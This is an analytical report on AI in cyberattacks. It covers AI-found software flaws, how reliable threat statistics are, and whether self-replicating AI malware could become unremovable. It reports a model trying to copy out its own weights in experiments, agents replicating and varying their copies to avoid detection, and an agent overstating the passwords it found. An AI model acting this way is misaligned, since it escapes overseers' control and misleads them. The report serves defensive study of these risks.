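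By Google's count, only about one in 431 of the flaws published in 2026 had been exploited by the end of August. A small security team can therefore start with the few flaws that attackers are using and leave many of the others until later. An AI-run worm could make that strategy less safe. Human attackers may ignore an obscure flaw because an exploit would take days to write, but a worm can try any flaw it finds on the machine it is attacking.

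### AI that finds and repairs flaws

Defenders also use AI to look for flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes two Google tools: Big Sleep, an AI agent that finds flaws, and CodeMender, which uses Gemini to repair them automatically. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, shows more clearly how many of the flaws AI finds get repaired.

Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws by late May 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. Mozilla could do this because it employs programmers who know the code.

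Open-source projects often depend on a few *maintainers*, many of them volunteers, who look after the code. Anthropic scans these projects and publishes a running count. The table compares the counts from May and November. Coopersmith (2026) sent the May count to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) published the November count.

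| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6% of those reported) | 629 (12% of those reported) |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the backlog tripled. Maintainers received nearly seven new reports for every flaw they repaired over the same period. Some of those reports were only a few weeks old by November, so the patched share may rise, but finding flaws is much faster than repairing them.

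VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower number of repairs, 217, which Poireault (2026) repeated in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public list of individual findings. The figure of 629 covers every flaw patched after Anthropic reported it, whether or not the maintainer replied. The higher figure is the better measure of repairs, though even by that count most of the work remains undone.

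VulnCheck also points out that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws it could trace to Anthropic. It takes this as a sign that the findings are less dangerous than Anthropic suggested. That may be so, but the number would also be low if a programme was repairing flaws before attackers found them.

### The delay before a repair protects anyone

In May, serious flaws found by Mythos took about two weeks to patch on average, according to The Indian Express. That average presumably covers only patched flaws. At the time, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, so the slowest fixes were still to come.

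This first delay is not always dangerous, because Anthropic usually keeps the details private for 90 days or until a patch is available. The risk increases when the patch comes out and attackers can study it. In one case described by Help Net Security, Hacktron's AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its publication, and five more within seven. A company that installed updates once a month could have been exposed for more than three weeks. The discovery protected customers who installed the patch quickly, but it may have put others at greater risk.

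People also have to check what the AI finds. Anthropic says this checking is now the bottleneck, and in October it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends reports without human review to maintainers who ask for them. Of 97 serious findings checked from an early version, 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were genuine but duplicated other reports or known problems, and one was wrong, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026).

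Maintainers have had mixed experiences. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which works on widely used encryption software, said Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better. But according to VulnCheck, of 34 published reports on curl, a program that transfers data between computers, curl's maintainers rejected 19, six were minor and nine were awaiting a decision. A false report can take a volunteer hours to rule out, which leaves less time to repair real flaws.

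AI can also suggest the repair, which should shorten the delay. Somebody still has to check that the repair fixes the flaw without breaking anything else, and then millions of users may have to install it.

### Welchia, the worm that installed patches

A worm that repairs computers might help when users are slow to install patches, and somebody released one in August 2003. The Blaster worm had begun spreading that month through a flaw in Windows, making computers restart. About a week later, another worm, Welchia, began entering computers through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch, and restarted the machine. Its author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004.

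Welchia sent out so many messages while searching for new machines that it slowed or blocked the networks it was supposed to protect. It disrupted the US Navy and Marine Corps intranet, and in September the State Department shut down its network for about nine hours to deal with the worm.

Better programming could have reduced the traffic but not eliminated it, because a counter-worm has to search for machines just as the original worm does. A counter-worm also starts later, when the harmful worm may already have infected, say, 1,000 times as many machines. If both double at the same rate, the harmful worm stays 1,000 times ahead until it begins to run out of machines to infect. By then, the counter-worm can only clean up machines that are already infected, provided the flaw is still open.

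A counter-worm patches computers without their owners' consent. A hospital may have delayed a patch because it stops a scanner from working, and an unexpected restart could interrupt a scan while a patient is in the machine. Good intentions might not protect the worm's author in court, as Morris's failed appeal suggests. Like Morris, the author may also be unable to recall the worm once it is spreading.

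Stopping an AI-run worm with a counter-worm would be even harder. Because installing one patch would not be enough, the counter-worm would have to find each machine's weaknesses, change its settings and replace its passwords, which could lock out the owner. If it went wrong, a program that could do all this on strangers' computers would be about as dangerous as the worm. Guan and colleagues suggest that organisations instead use similar AI to test their own machines, where they can choose when it runs, check each repair and switch it off.

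## How far can the threat reports be trusted?

Security companies, AI companies and government agencies publish threat reports, which are accounts of attacks. These reports are usually much more reliable about individual cases than about how common AI-driven attacks are. Nobody has a complete list of attacks, and the percentages in the headlines measure very different things.

### Twelve files out of 405

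The best count so far is Unit 42's, published in August 2026. Its analysts found 12 of their 405 AI-linked malware samples (about 3%) on customers' computers. A similar number of the files, roughly 15 to 20, appeared in records of network traffic.

This figure is a share of files, not of attacks. Unit 42 took the files from VirusTotal, published research and its own scanning service, and many were never meant to harm anyone. Some attacked only the computer they were running on. Others demanded payment to a Bitcoin address that nobody could have withdrawn money from.

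Unit 42 nevertheless concluded that malware authors had not yet used AI to get past real defences, and the title of Kovacs (2026), *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, makes a similar claim. The 3% figure cannot support this conclusion, because a demonstration that nobody released does not count as a failed attack.

The 12 files are also a mixed group. Eight were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that several researchers believe was partly written with a language model. (The study's text says seven, but its list has eight, which brings the total to 12.) Another, a fake recipe app, counts as one file although it turned up at more than 50 organisations. A third program was included only because it arrived with AI-themed bait. Unit 42 does not describe any of the 12 as calling a model while running.

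There are several reasons why the count could be too low:

- The search of customers' computers covered December 2024 to June 2025, so it ended before Ukraine reported PROMPTSTEAL.
- The analysts searched for exact file fingerprints, which change if a single character of the file changes. They could have missed a disguised copy of malware they already knew.
- The records came from one company's customers, who may not have included PROMPTSTEAL's victims.

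The company says its products blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer. But it could check only files that somebody had already identified, and the number of undetected attacks is unknown. The study is much better evidence about what public malware collections contain. Most of the "AI malware" in them is tests and demonstrations, so an increase in samples does not mean that attacks are growing at the same rate.

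### Where the 84% came from

In October 2026, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) reported that criminals had used AI in more than eight in ten attacks. The figure comes from the *Ransomware Risk Report* by Semperis, a company that sells protection for the systems that manage employees' accounts and passwords. Semperis surveyed 1,200 IT and security workers, all from organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (2026).

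Semperis' definition is broad, covering attacks that "weaponized AI in some way". Clubic's *En France, 1 attaque par ransomware sur 5 aurait exploité les systèmes* (2026) splits the 84% into attacks where the attackers used AI (40%) and attacks where they exploited the victim's AI agents or systems (44%). More than half of the total therefore concerns the victims' AI. The definition would presumably cover an attacker who asks a company's chatbot where the payroll files are.

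Adding the two numbers is correct only if no attack involved both, or if people could choose only one answer. If the two were independent, the share of attacks with at least one of them would be

1 − (0.60 × 0.56) ≈ 66%

The results for France raise a bigger doubt. Respondents there said attackers exploited the victim's AI in 20% of attacks but used their own AI in only 1%. Ransomware groups work across borders, so it is hard to see why they would use AI in 40% of attacks overall but almost never in France. Respondents in different countries may have understood the question differently, or guessed differently.

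Threat reports probably involve some guessing about how attackers used AI, because a victim sees the locked files and the ransom note but not the attacker's screen. In the 3AM attack on British schools, Bitdefender's analyst had the exact time of each command but still could not tell whether an AI agent was sending them.

Other surveys in 2026 produced different figures. The email security company Proofpoint (2026) surveyed 953 security professionals in 12 countries and found that 65% of organisations hit by ransomware thought AI had made the attack more effective. The reported gains came mainly from more convincing phishing, impersonation and theft of logins, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (2026).

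Nairametrics' *AI cyberattacks surge 56%, cost businesses $6.04 million per breach* (2026) covers two more. INTERPOL, the international police organisation, found that AI had enabled 55% of reported cybercrime in Africa, using survey data from 36 countries. IBM found that just over a quarter of organisations that had suffered a malicious attack called it AI-driven. Deepfakes made up 45% of those attacks and AI-generated malware only 19%. The share of all malicious attacks that involved AI-generated malware was therefore roughly

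0.25 × 0.19 ≈ 5%

So even IBM's lower headline figure is mostly about something other than malware.

### The paper MIT withdrew

A year before the Semperis survey, a similar number caused a scandal. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, linked 80.83% of ransomware attacks to AI. Two of its four authors worked for Safe Security, which sells AI-based software for assessing cyber risk.

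The paper did not examine 2,811 attacks for signs of AI. It labelled certain criminal groups as AI users and then counted everything those groups did in 2023 and 2024. The eight groups in its table account for 2,272 attacks, which is exactly the number behind the 80.83%. Eight labels therefore decided the result, and LockBit alone supplied 815 attacks. If that one label is wrong, the share falls to

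(2,272 − 815) ÷ 2,811 ≈ 52%

Some of the labels were based on very little evidence. The source for the group Akira was an article predicting that it would start using AI in 2025, which was after the counted attacks had taken place. Gooding (2025), in *Security community slams MIT-linked report claiming AI powers 80% of ransomware*, found that none of the US government advisories cited in the paper mentioned AI. FunkSec, for which there is better evidence of AI use, carried out 74 of the attacks, or 2.6%. The paper also gave WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered malware, though neither contained AI.

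Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher who follows many of these groups, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). MIT Sloan took the paper down for revision. Siegel said its main points were that criminals were using more AI and that somebody should find a way to measure this. MIT also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

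Gooding contrasts the paper with two broader reports from 2025. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, described criminals using AI for fraudulent emails and cloned voices, but knew of AI-driven malware only as demonstrations. Verizon's annual study of data breaches found no evidence that AI was running ransomware attacks.

Beaumont also said that he had never seen an AI ransomware incident. His testimony is useful because he has seen a lot of ransomware, but it has the same weakness as the victims' answers. If a criminal used a chatbot to fix a script, neither the victim nor an investigator would necessarily know.

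The 80% and 84% figures do not support each other, although they are close, because one counts attacks by labelled groups and the other counts victims' opinions about two different uses of AI.

| Source | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Semperis | 84% | Ransomware attacks in which, according to victims, attackers used AI or exploited the victim's AI |
| Siegel and colleagues (withdrawn) | 81% | Ransomware attacks by groups labelled as AI users |
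| Proofpoint | 65% | Ransomware victims who thought AI made the attack more effective |
| INTERPOL | 55% | Reported cybercrime in Africa that AI enabled |
| IBM | Just over 25% | Organisations that called a malicious attack AI-driven |

### "AI used somewhere" and "AI ran the attack"

A simple example shows how much the definition matters. Suppose a ransomware attack consists of eight jobs, such as choosing the victim, writing the first email, breaking in and translating the ransom note. For each job, criminals use AI 20% of the time, and each choice is independent of the others. The share of attacks with AI in at least one job is

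1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 83%

The share in which AI does all eight jobs is

0.2⁸ ≈ 0.0003%

If "AI ran the attack" means that AI did at least six of the eight jobs, the share is about 0.12%, or one attack in 800. A journalist could accurately report either 83% or 0.12% about the same criminals.

In reality, a gang that uses AI for one job is more likely to use it for others. This would lower the 83% and raise the 0.12%, but probably still leave a large gap. Securin (2026) found this pattern in a study of 7,061 ransomware victims, where criminal groups commonly used AI to write and translate messages and fix scripts, but only a small number of campaigns depended on it. Securin sells AI-based security software, so it had little to gain by playing AI down.

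Sophos (2026), another security company, asked victims how their attacks began. The most common causes were malicious emails and phishing, and 79% of the attacks started with a compromised account. A model may have written some of those emails, but the victims would have needed much the same protection if a person had written them.

### Did an AI write this code?

Investigators rarely see a criminal's conversation with a chatbot, so they look for signs of AI use in the code. For example, Google Threat Intelligence Group believed that criminals had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit because the script had detailed help menus and was full of textbook-style explanatory comments. It also contained an invented severity score. Security specialists give these scores to known flaws, but this flaw wasn't public.

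Attackers linked to Russia used malware called CANFAIL in Ukraine. Its code contained comments pointing out which blocks did nothing. A programmer who added useless code as a disguise would have little reason to label it.

Some clues are much stronger than others. An analyst can combine them with the rule

new odds = old odds × (how often the clue appears in AI-written code ÷ how often it appears in human code)

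Suppose the analyst starts by thinking that one script in five is AI-written, or odds of 1 to 4. If textbook comments appear in 60% of AI-written scripts and 5% of human ones, finding them multiplies the odds by 12, which makes them 3 to 1, or a 75% chance. If the script also contains an invented severity score, and such scores are 20 times as common in AI-written scripts as in human ones, the odds rise to 60 to 1, or about 98%.

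These rates are made up, and nobody has good ones for criminals' code. If 30% of human programmers wrote such comments, finding them would mean only a 33% chance that AI wrote the code. The rule also assumes that the clues are independent, but a careful programmer may write both long comments and detailed help menus.

Development speed is a weaker clue. Unit 42 interpreted seven versions of FunkSec in six days as a sign of AI help, but a programmer without AI can also produce a new version every day by changing a few lines.

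An attacker can easily remove the comments, so the method will miss some AI-written code. Even when the method works, the style of a script is evidence that AI wrote the script, not that AI found the flaw. Somebody could discover a flaw by hand and ask a chatbot to write the exploit. Google's belief that AI helped with the discovery depends more on the type of flaw, which is a less direct clue.

Even an obvious AI component may do nothing. SecuriTricks' *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware* (2026) describes an information-stealing program, examined by Unit 42, that was supposed to call an OpenAI model. The feature did not work, and the analysts called it "AI theater". A second program did use a model, to judge whether a computer was safe to infect before installing more malware.

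### The dispute over GTG-1002

An AI company can see the requests an attacker sends to its model, which are better evidence of AI use than the style of a script. But outsiders usually have to rely on the company's account of what those requests contained. This was the main problem with Anthropic's November 2025 report on GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage operation in which Claude did most of the hands-on work.

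Anthropic called the operation a "fundamental shift", but a consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* summed up the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". Beaumont complained that the report contained no *indicators of compromise*, which are traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can look for on their own networks. According to CyberScoop, he also said that the techniques were standard and that existing tools could detect them.

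Some critics went further and called Anthropic's report "made up", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covered doubts about how much Claude had done by itself. Other specialists thought the report confirmed what they already feared.

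There are reasonable arguments for keeping such details private. Publishing them may help identify victims, and it lets the attackers know what to change. Full records of the conversations could contain stolen data and a usable guide to the attack. GTG-1002 also relied mainly on free security tools, so many of the file fingerprints might have matched software that legitimate testers use.

Indicators would also have settled only part of the dispute. An internet address in a victim's records can confirm that somebody broke in, but it can't show whether a person or a model chose each command. Checking Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80–90% of the work would require the company's own records.

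Anthropic could have shown those records to outside investigators in confidence, even if it had good reasons not to publish them. OpenAI did this with METR after the Hugging Face breach. The critics were therefore right that Anthropic asked people to accept too much on trust.

The suggestion that Anthropic invented the operation is much less convincing. The report included unflattering details, such as Claude claiming to have found passwords that did not work. Other organisations have since found agents doing similar work, including those that sent their notes to Amazon's decoys. These cases make Anthropic's account more plausible, although they cannot confirm the percentage.

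Attackers may also become harder to identify. Anthropic says in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. Investigators who saw simultaneous attacks on many organisations might previously have suspected a government, but one person with a group of AI agents can now carry out such attacks.

### Who benefits from a large or small threat?

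Almost everyone who publishes evidence about AI attacks has some interest in the result, and the interest can run in either direction.

| Publisher | Reasons to make the threat look large | Reasons to make it look small |
|---|---|---|
| Security companies | Worried customers buy protection | Customers want to hear that the products they own already work |
| AI companies | A dangerous model also sounds like a capable one | Misuse can bring lawsuits, regulation and lost customers |
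| Researchers | Alarming results attract attention and funding | Debunking a famous claim also attracts attention |
| Governments | A serious threat can justify bigger budgets and new powers | Officials may want to avoid panic or hide their own operations |

Unit 42 acknowledges that market demand for "AI impact" feeds a cycle of hype in its own industry, which makes AI-enabled campaigns look more prominent than they are. Gooding, who writes for the security company Socket, gives the example of a survey sponsored by the security company CrowdStrike, in which 38% of security chiefs named AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern. The figure measures how worried they are, and reading about other surveys presumably contributed to the worry of some of them.

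Chris Inglis, a former White House cyber director, told CBS News that autonomous ransomware attacks were already happening. The article disclosed that he sits on the board of Semperis, a security company. That doesn't make him wrong, and he also said that the weakness that lets an attacker reach a company's AI probably existed before, which does little to help sell new products.

A finding deserves more weight when it goes against the publisher's interest. Unit 42's low count partly does, but the company could also use it to advertise that its products had blocked everything.

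### Counting posts on criminal forums

Criminal forums show what attackers are discussing. Computer Weekly's *The ‘year of AI’* (2026) reports a count presented by Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official who now works for the anti-ransomware company Halcyon. In her count, posts about AI on dark-web forums rose from 38 in December 2025 to nearly 1,500 in February 2026.

Halcyon sells protection against ransomware, so its study is not independent. The total may also include questions, jokes and repeated advertisements. An independent team could separate accounts of real use from the rest in a random sample of the posts, which would be far more informative than the total.

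The starting figure looks suspiciously low as well. Kaiser said that forums had hardly mentioned AI hacking tools before 2026, but the same talk covered WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals that appeared in 2023. WormGPT's "official" channel on the messaging app Telegram had more than 15,000 members. Some of the increase may reflect which forums and words Halcyon searched. The channel's members were not necessarily all criminals, because anyone can join out of curiosity, including researchers and police officers.

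Forums are useful for learning what criminals want and how much they pay, but they are unreliable evidence of what the products can do, because sellers exaggerate. Xanthorox's sellers, for example, exaggerated when they called it independent.

### A scale of evidence

The scale below grades cases by the evidence for what the AI did, from a bare claim to a detailed record that outsiders have examined.

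| Grade | Evidence for the AI's role | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | Somebody says so in a survey, an advertisement or an unsupported label | The 84% and 80% figures; Xanthorox's advertisements |
| 2. Sample | A file contains an AI feature, but nobody has confirmed a victim | HONESTCUE, CLOSEDQUORUM, PromptLock |
| 3. Inference | Investigators work it out from the code or the timing | The criminals' zero-day, FunkSec, 3AM |
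| 4. Private record | An AI company saw the requests, but outsiders cannot check them | GTG-2002, GTG-1002 |
| 5. Separate investigations | Several organisations have evidence of their own | PROMPTSTEAL, ARTEX |
| 6. Examined forensic record | Outsiders have studied detailed records of what the AI did | The Hugging Face breach |

PROMPTSTEAL gets its grade because CERT-UA investigated the attack and Google separately studied the malware. Anyone with a copy of the malware can also read the requests it sends to the model. The FBI, Microsoft, Amazon and several security companies all had evidence on ARTEX, though it concerned different attacks.

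The Hugging Face breach is the best-documented case because the victim, OpenAI and METR each analysed it. However, OpenAI could remove some information from METR's report.

Each grade applies to a particular statement, not to the whole case. Nobody seriously doubts that somebody broke into the British schools' networks, and only the AI's part is an inference. PromptLock's creators published a full account of how it works, so its low grade means only that it had no victims. The strong evidence that attackers used ARTEX does not establish how many organisations Vapor Panda breached.

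A statement with a low grade may still be true. AI may well have played some part in 84% of ransomware attacks, if that includes minor uses such as translating a ransom note, but a survey of victims cannot establish this.

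## Could AI-driven malware become impossible to remove?

Ordinary malware can already survive years of attempts to remove it. The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and was still on nearly a million computers six years later, even though its makers had abandoned it. The fear with AI-driven malware is that surviving copies would stay active and keep finding new machines, money and software flaws by themselves. No known malware has done this, but researchers have demonstrated several of the necessary abilities separately.

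### Rogue replication

Air and colleagues credit METR with introducing the *rogue replication* threat model in 2024. In this scenario, AI agents acquire money and processors and evade attempts to shut them down. Somebody may release the agents deliberately, or an agent may act on its own. The agents don't have to break into computers to spread, because they can rent computers with their money, which may come from online fraud.

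*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, an essay written at CeSIA, an AI safety centre in Paris, argues that an agent that earns more than its processor costs can pay for a second copy, and that the number of copies can grow exponentially for a while. The essay calls an agent that can also adapt "unkillable", because copies could lie dormant on private computers and a single survivor could restart the spread. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that the copies best at hiding and making money would replace the others through natural selection, so the population would become harder to remove.

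AI companies have since given the scenario less weight. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy originally included autonomous replication among its thresholds for stronger safeguards, but Anthropic removed it in 2026. OpenAI now treats autonomous replication as a research topic that no longer affects releases.

Critics also doubt that such agents could grow unnoticed. A larger group uses more processors and moves more money, which gives investigators more to find. Legitimate companies would also have far more computing power than the agents. But police have struggled to eliminate human hacker networks, and agents could likewise work in small, separate groups.

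Malware must meet five conditions to last in this way. It needs a model's files, enough processors to run them, and a way to pay for or steal those processors. It also has to escape detection and adapt faster than defenders remove it.

### Getting the files

Anyone can already download an open-weight model. In Palisade's experiments, some agents downloaded the model from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the attacking machine, although nobody had suggested this.

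Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that deleting a model is a problem even if its maker never releases it. Training spreads copies of the model over many chips and saves more copies along the way, so a company could delete them all and still be unable to prove it. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an external hard drive.

A closed model would have to escape from its maker's computers or be stolen. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its own files in 35–80% of trials. The researchers had first trained it on documents indicating that its maker would retrain it to obey harmful requests. Without this training, the rate was 0.5%. The result shows that a model may try to escape under particular conditions, but not that it could get past a company's real security.

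*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, October 2026) still described full escape as hypothetical, although agents had already broken out of test environments and into other systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for instance, depended throughout on models running on OpenAI's computers.

### Finding enough processors

Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Most computers still don't have enough GPUs to run one.

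In October 2026, Anthropic examined whether self-copying AI could run on household devices instead of in data centres. *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reports that a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, could set up a working AI server on eight of nine types of hardware. The researchers also split a larger model, Gemma 4 26B, across 15 cheap Android TV boxes, which together produced 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, a 100-token command would take more than four minutes.

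Only one open-weight model, GLM-5.2, completed the whole copying sequence without help. It reached all eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. However, the researchers had left an unprotected connection open on each device. GLM-5.2 was also far too big to run on the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each one.

*Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, on the Czech news site Centrum.cz, gives Anthropic's estimate for a much larger network. A network of hijacked devices about the size of Kimwolf, a real one that used similar TV boxes, could hold some 133,000 copies of a model. Nobody could switch off all the boxes at once, but their combined computing power would be at most that of about 40 H100s, a common data-centre GPU, or five ordinary AI servers with eight GPUs each. More than 3,300 copies would therefore have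 to share the equivalent of one H100.

For now, models small enough to run on cheap devices can't drive this kind of malware reliably. Gaming computers are more plausible hosts. Air and colleagues say that Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself in a third of its attempts, is small enough for a top consumer graphics card, though they ran it on a data-centre GPU. The Toronto worm also used a small model on a single powerful GPU, so the fact that large models need scarce hardware is only partly reassuring.

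### Paying for them or stealing them

Air and colleagues put the rent for a suitable GPU at $1 to $2 an hour, or $720 to $1,440 for 30 days. If a copy earns r dollars an hour, costs c dollars an hour and needs S dollars to start another copy, then

time to fund a new copy = S ÷ (r − c)

Suppose a copy of the malware earns $2 an hour, its GPU costs $1.50 an hour and a new copy needs $360 to get started. The surplus of $0.50 an hour can fund a new copy every 720 hours, or 30 days. If earnings fall to $1.50 an hour, the copy can pay for its own GPU but not for new copies, and if they fall further, it eventually loses the GPU.

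Criminals' agents have stolen things worth more than $2 an hour, but people ran those operations and presumably kept the proceeds. No agent is publicly known to have supported itself for months. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how the two technologies interact, suggests that an "unstoppable autonomous agent" might have a cryptocurrency wallet. The agent could then hold money without a bank account, but it would still need a company willing to rent to it. Some companies ask for very little identification, and an agent could also pay a person to rent for it.

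Malware that steals computing power avoids the bill, but it also has to hide from the computer's owner.

### Escaping detection

Self-copying AI leaves plenty of evidence, such as large file transfers and unexplained new AI servers. But Air and colleagues found that their agents used several transfer methods and set up each copy differently, so a defender could not rely on a single pattern to detect copies.

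None of this shows that the agents can hide from people who are looking for them. Palisade's servers had no intrusion detection, and the Toronto researchers deliberately gave their agents no way to disguise themselves. O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, knew of nobody who had spread malware with a locally run language model outside research. A few well-hidden copies could have escaped notice, but people would have noticed an outbreak on the scale of WannaCry.

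### Adapting faster than defenders clean up

Cleaning usually ends an outbreak because people patch the machine at the same time, so the worm cannot return. An AI-run worm might get back in through another flaw. If cleaned machines remain as vulnerable as before, the equation for a spreading worm gains one term:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N) − γI

As before, the worm has infected I of N vulnerable machines, β is its contact rate and γ is the share of infected machines that defenders clean per unit of time. The outbreak stops growing when the two terms are equal, which gives

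I/N = 1 − γ/β

Suppose each infected machine initially infects another every five days (β = 0.2 per day), and defenders take ten days on average to clean one (γ = 0.1 per day). The share of infected machines then settles at half and stays there indefinitely, even though defenders keep cleaning them. If defenders take only four days (γ = 0.25 per day), the outbreak dies out. Malware that can adapt therefore survives only if it also spreads faster than defenders remove it.

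Anthropic's experiments offer some evidence that copies can improve. When Qwen3.5-9B passed notes from one generation to the next, its success in setting up new servers rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, Centrum.cz reports. This is a limited kind of evolution, because only the notes changed, not the model. No experiment has yet tested an AI-run worm against a security team that was also learning.

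### Why Conficker lasted

Conficker spread without needing any such ability, by exploiting a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched a month before the worm appeared. Later versions also spread through USB sticks and weak passwords. In its first months, the worm disrupted organisations including the French navy and Britain's Ministry of Defence.

Infected computers tried a new list of web domains every day to receive orders. A group of companies and researchers began registering or blocking the domains, and the makers responded with a version that generated 50,000 a day. Many people expected a major attack on 1 April 2009, when this version was due to start using its new list, but none came. The makers used some of the computers that month to send spam and sell fake antivirus software.

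The worm lasted because many owners never cleaned their computers. National campaigns to help them did not visibly speed up the decline in infections. But once the worm's makers were gone, the remaining copies could do little except try to spread and wait for instructions.

Conficker is therefore good evidence that malware can persist without doing much harm. An AI-run worm might be more dangerous, because it would not need its makers to tell it what to do next. But the old, neglected computers where Conficker survived are poorly suited to running a language model. Copies on them would need a GPU on another machine, which somebody is more likely to be looking after.

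### The network that two models always broke into

On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with separate systems for office work, management and research. Its protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic and security software on the machines. Unlike in its earlier tests, the institute had not planted a way in.

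The models were given the goal of gaining administrator control of the research systems, but no instructions for reaching it. The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
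| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in a row are unlikely to be luck, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would achieve this only about 5% of the time. Both Astra models formed and tested theories about the network and built tools when needed.

The institute had spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute thinks the models can probably do more than the test showed.

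But the conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a Windows feature that protects passwords was off. A set-up error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, although they still had no login details. Most importantly for whether malware could survive removal, no person or AI was responding to the attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who said the result was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

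Haigh nevertheless thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves. That is reasonable, because many real networks are less well protected than Zero Energy. The test shows that AI can get through a well-protected network by itself, but the models didn't have to copy themselves or stay there afterwards.

### If open-weight models catch up

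Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' hacking skills during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months.

Any more exact date is an extrapolation. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September 2026. Adding the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured in July gives January to April 2027, and Epoch's estimate points to the later part of that range. AISI warned that its figure could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the biggest recent jumps in ability.

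If they did, a criminal could attack networks like Zero Energy without an AI company watching. Each successful attack might also give the malware access to more GPUs and login details. Defenders could use the same model to look for weaknesses first, but they would have to repair what it found.

Such a model would probably still be large. GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, so a full copy needs at least 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Running a model that large on small devices instead would take too long. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Even if the model had to write only a tenth of them, Anthropic's 15 TV boxes would take about seven months at 0.39 tokens per second. Smaller models are improving, but nobody knows when one that fits on a home computer will match Astra.

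### How the odds combine

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the five conditions has a 50% chance of being met within some period. If they are independent, the chance that all five are met is

0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

But a more capable model might be better at earning money, hiding and breaking in all at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance of rapid progress, in which case each condition has a 90% chance, and otherwise each has only a 10% chance. Every condition still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all five becomes

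0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30%

Conditions can also work against each other. A large model may adapt well but need rare hardware, while a small one can run in many places but adapts badly. Suppose a large model has a 10% chance of finding enough processors and a 90% chance of adapting fast enough, and a small model has the reverse. The chance of meeting both conditions is then 9% for either model, compared with 25% if two 50% chances were independent. With the other three conditions at 50%, the total is

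0.09 × 0.5³ ≈ 1%

| Relationship between the conditions | Chance that all five are met |
|---|---|
| Large models lack hardware and small ones lack skill | 1% |
| Independent | 3% |
| Rapid progress helps with all of them | 30% |
| All are met or none are | 50% |

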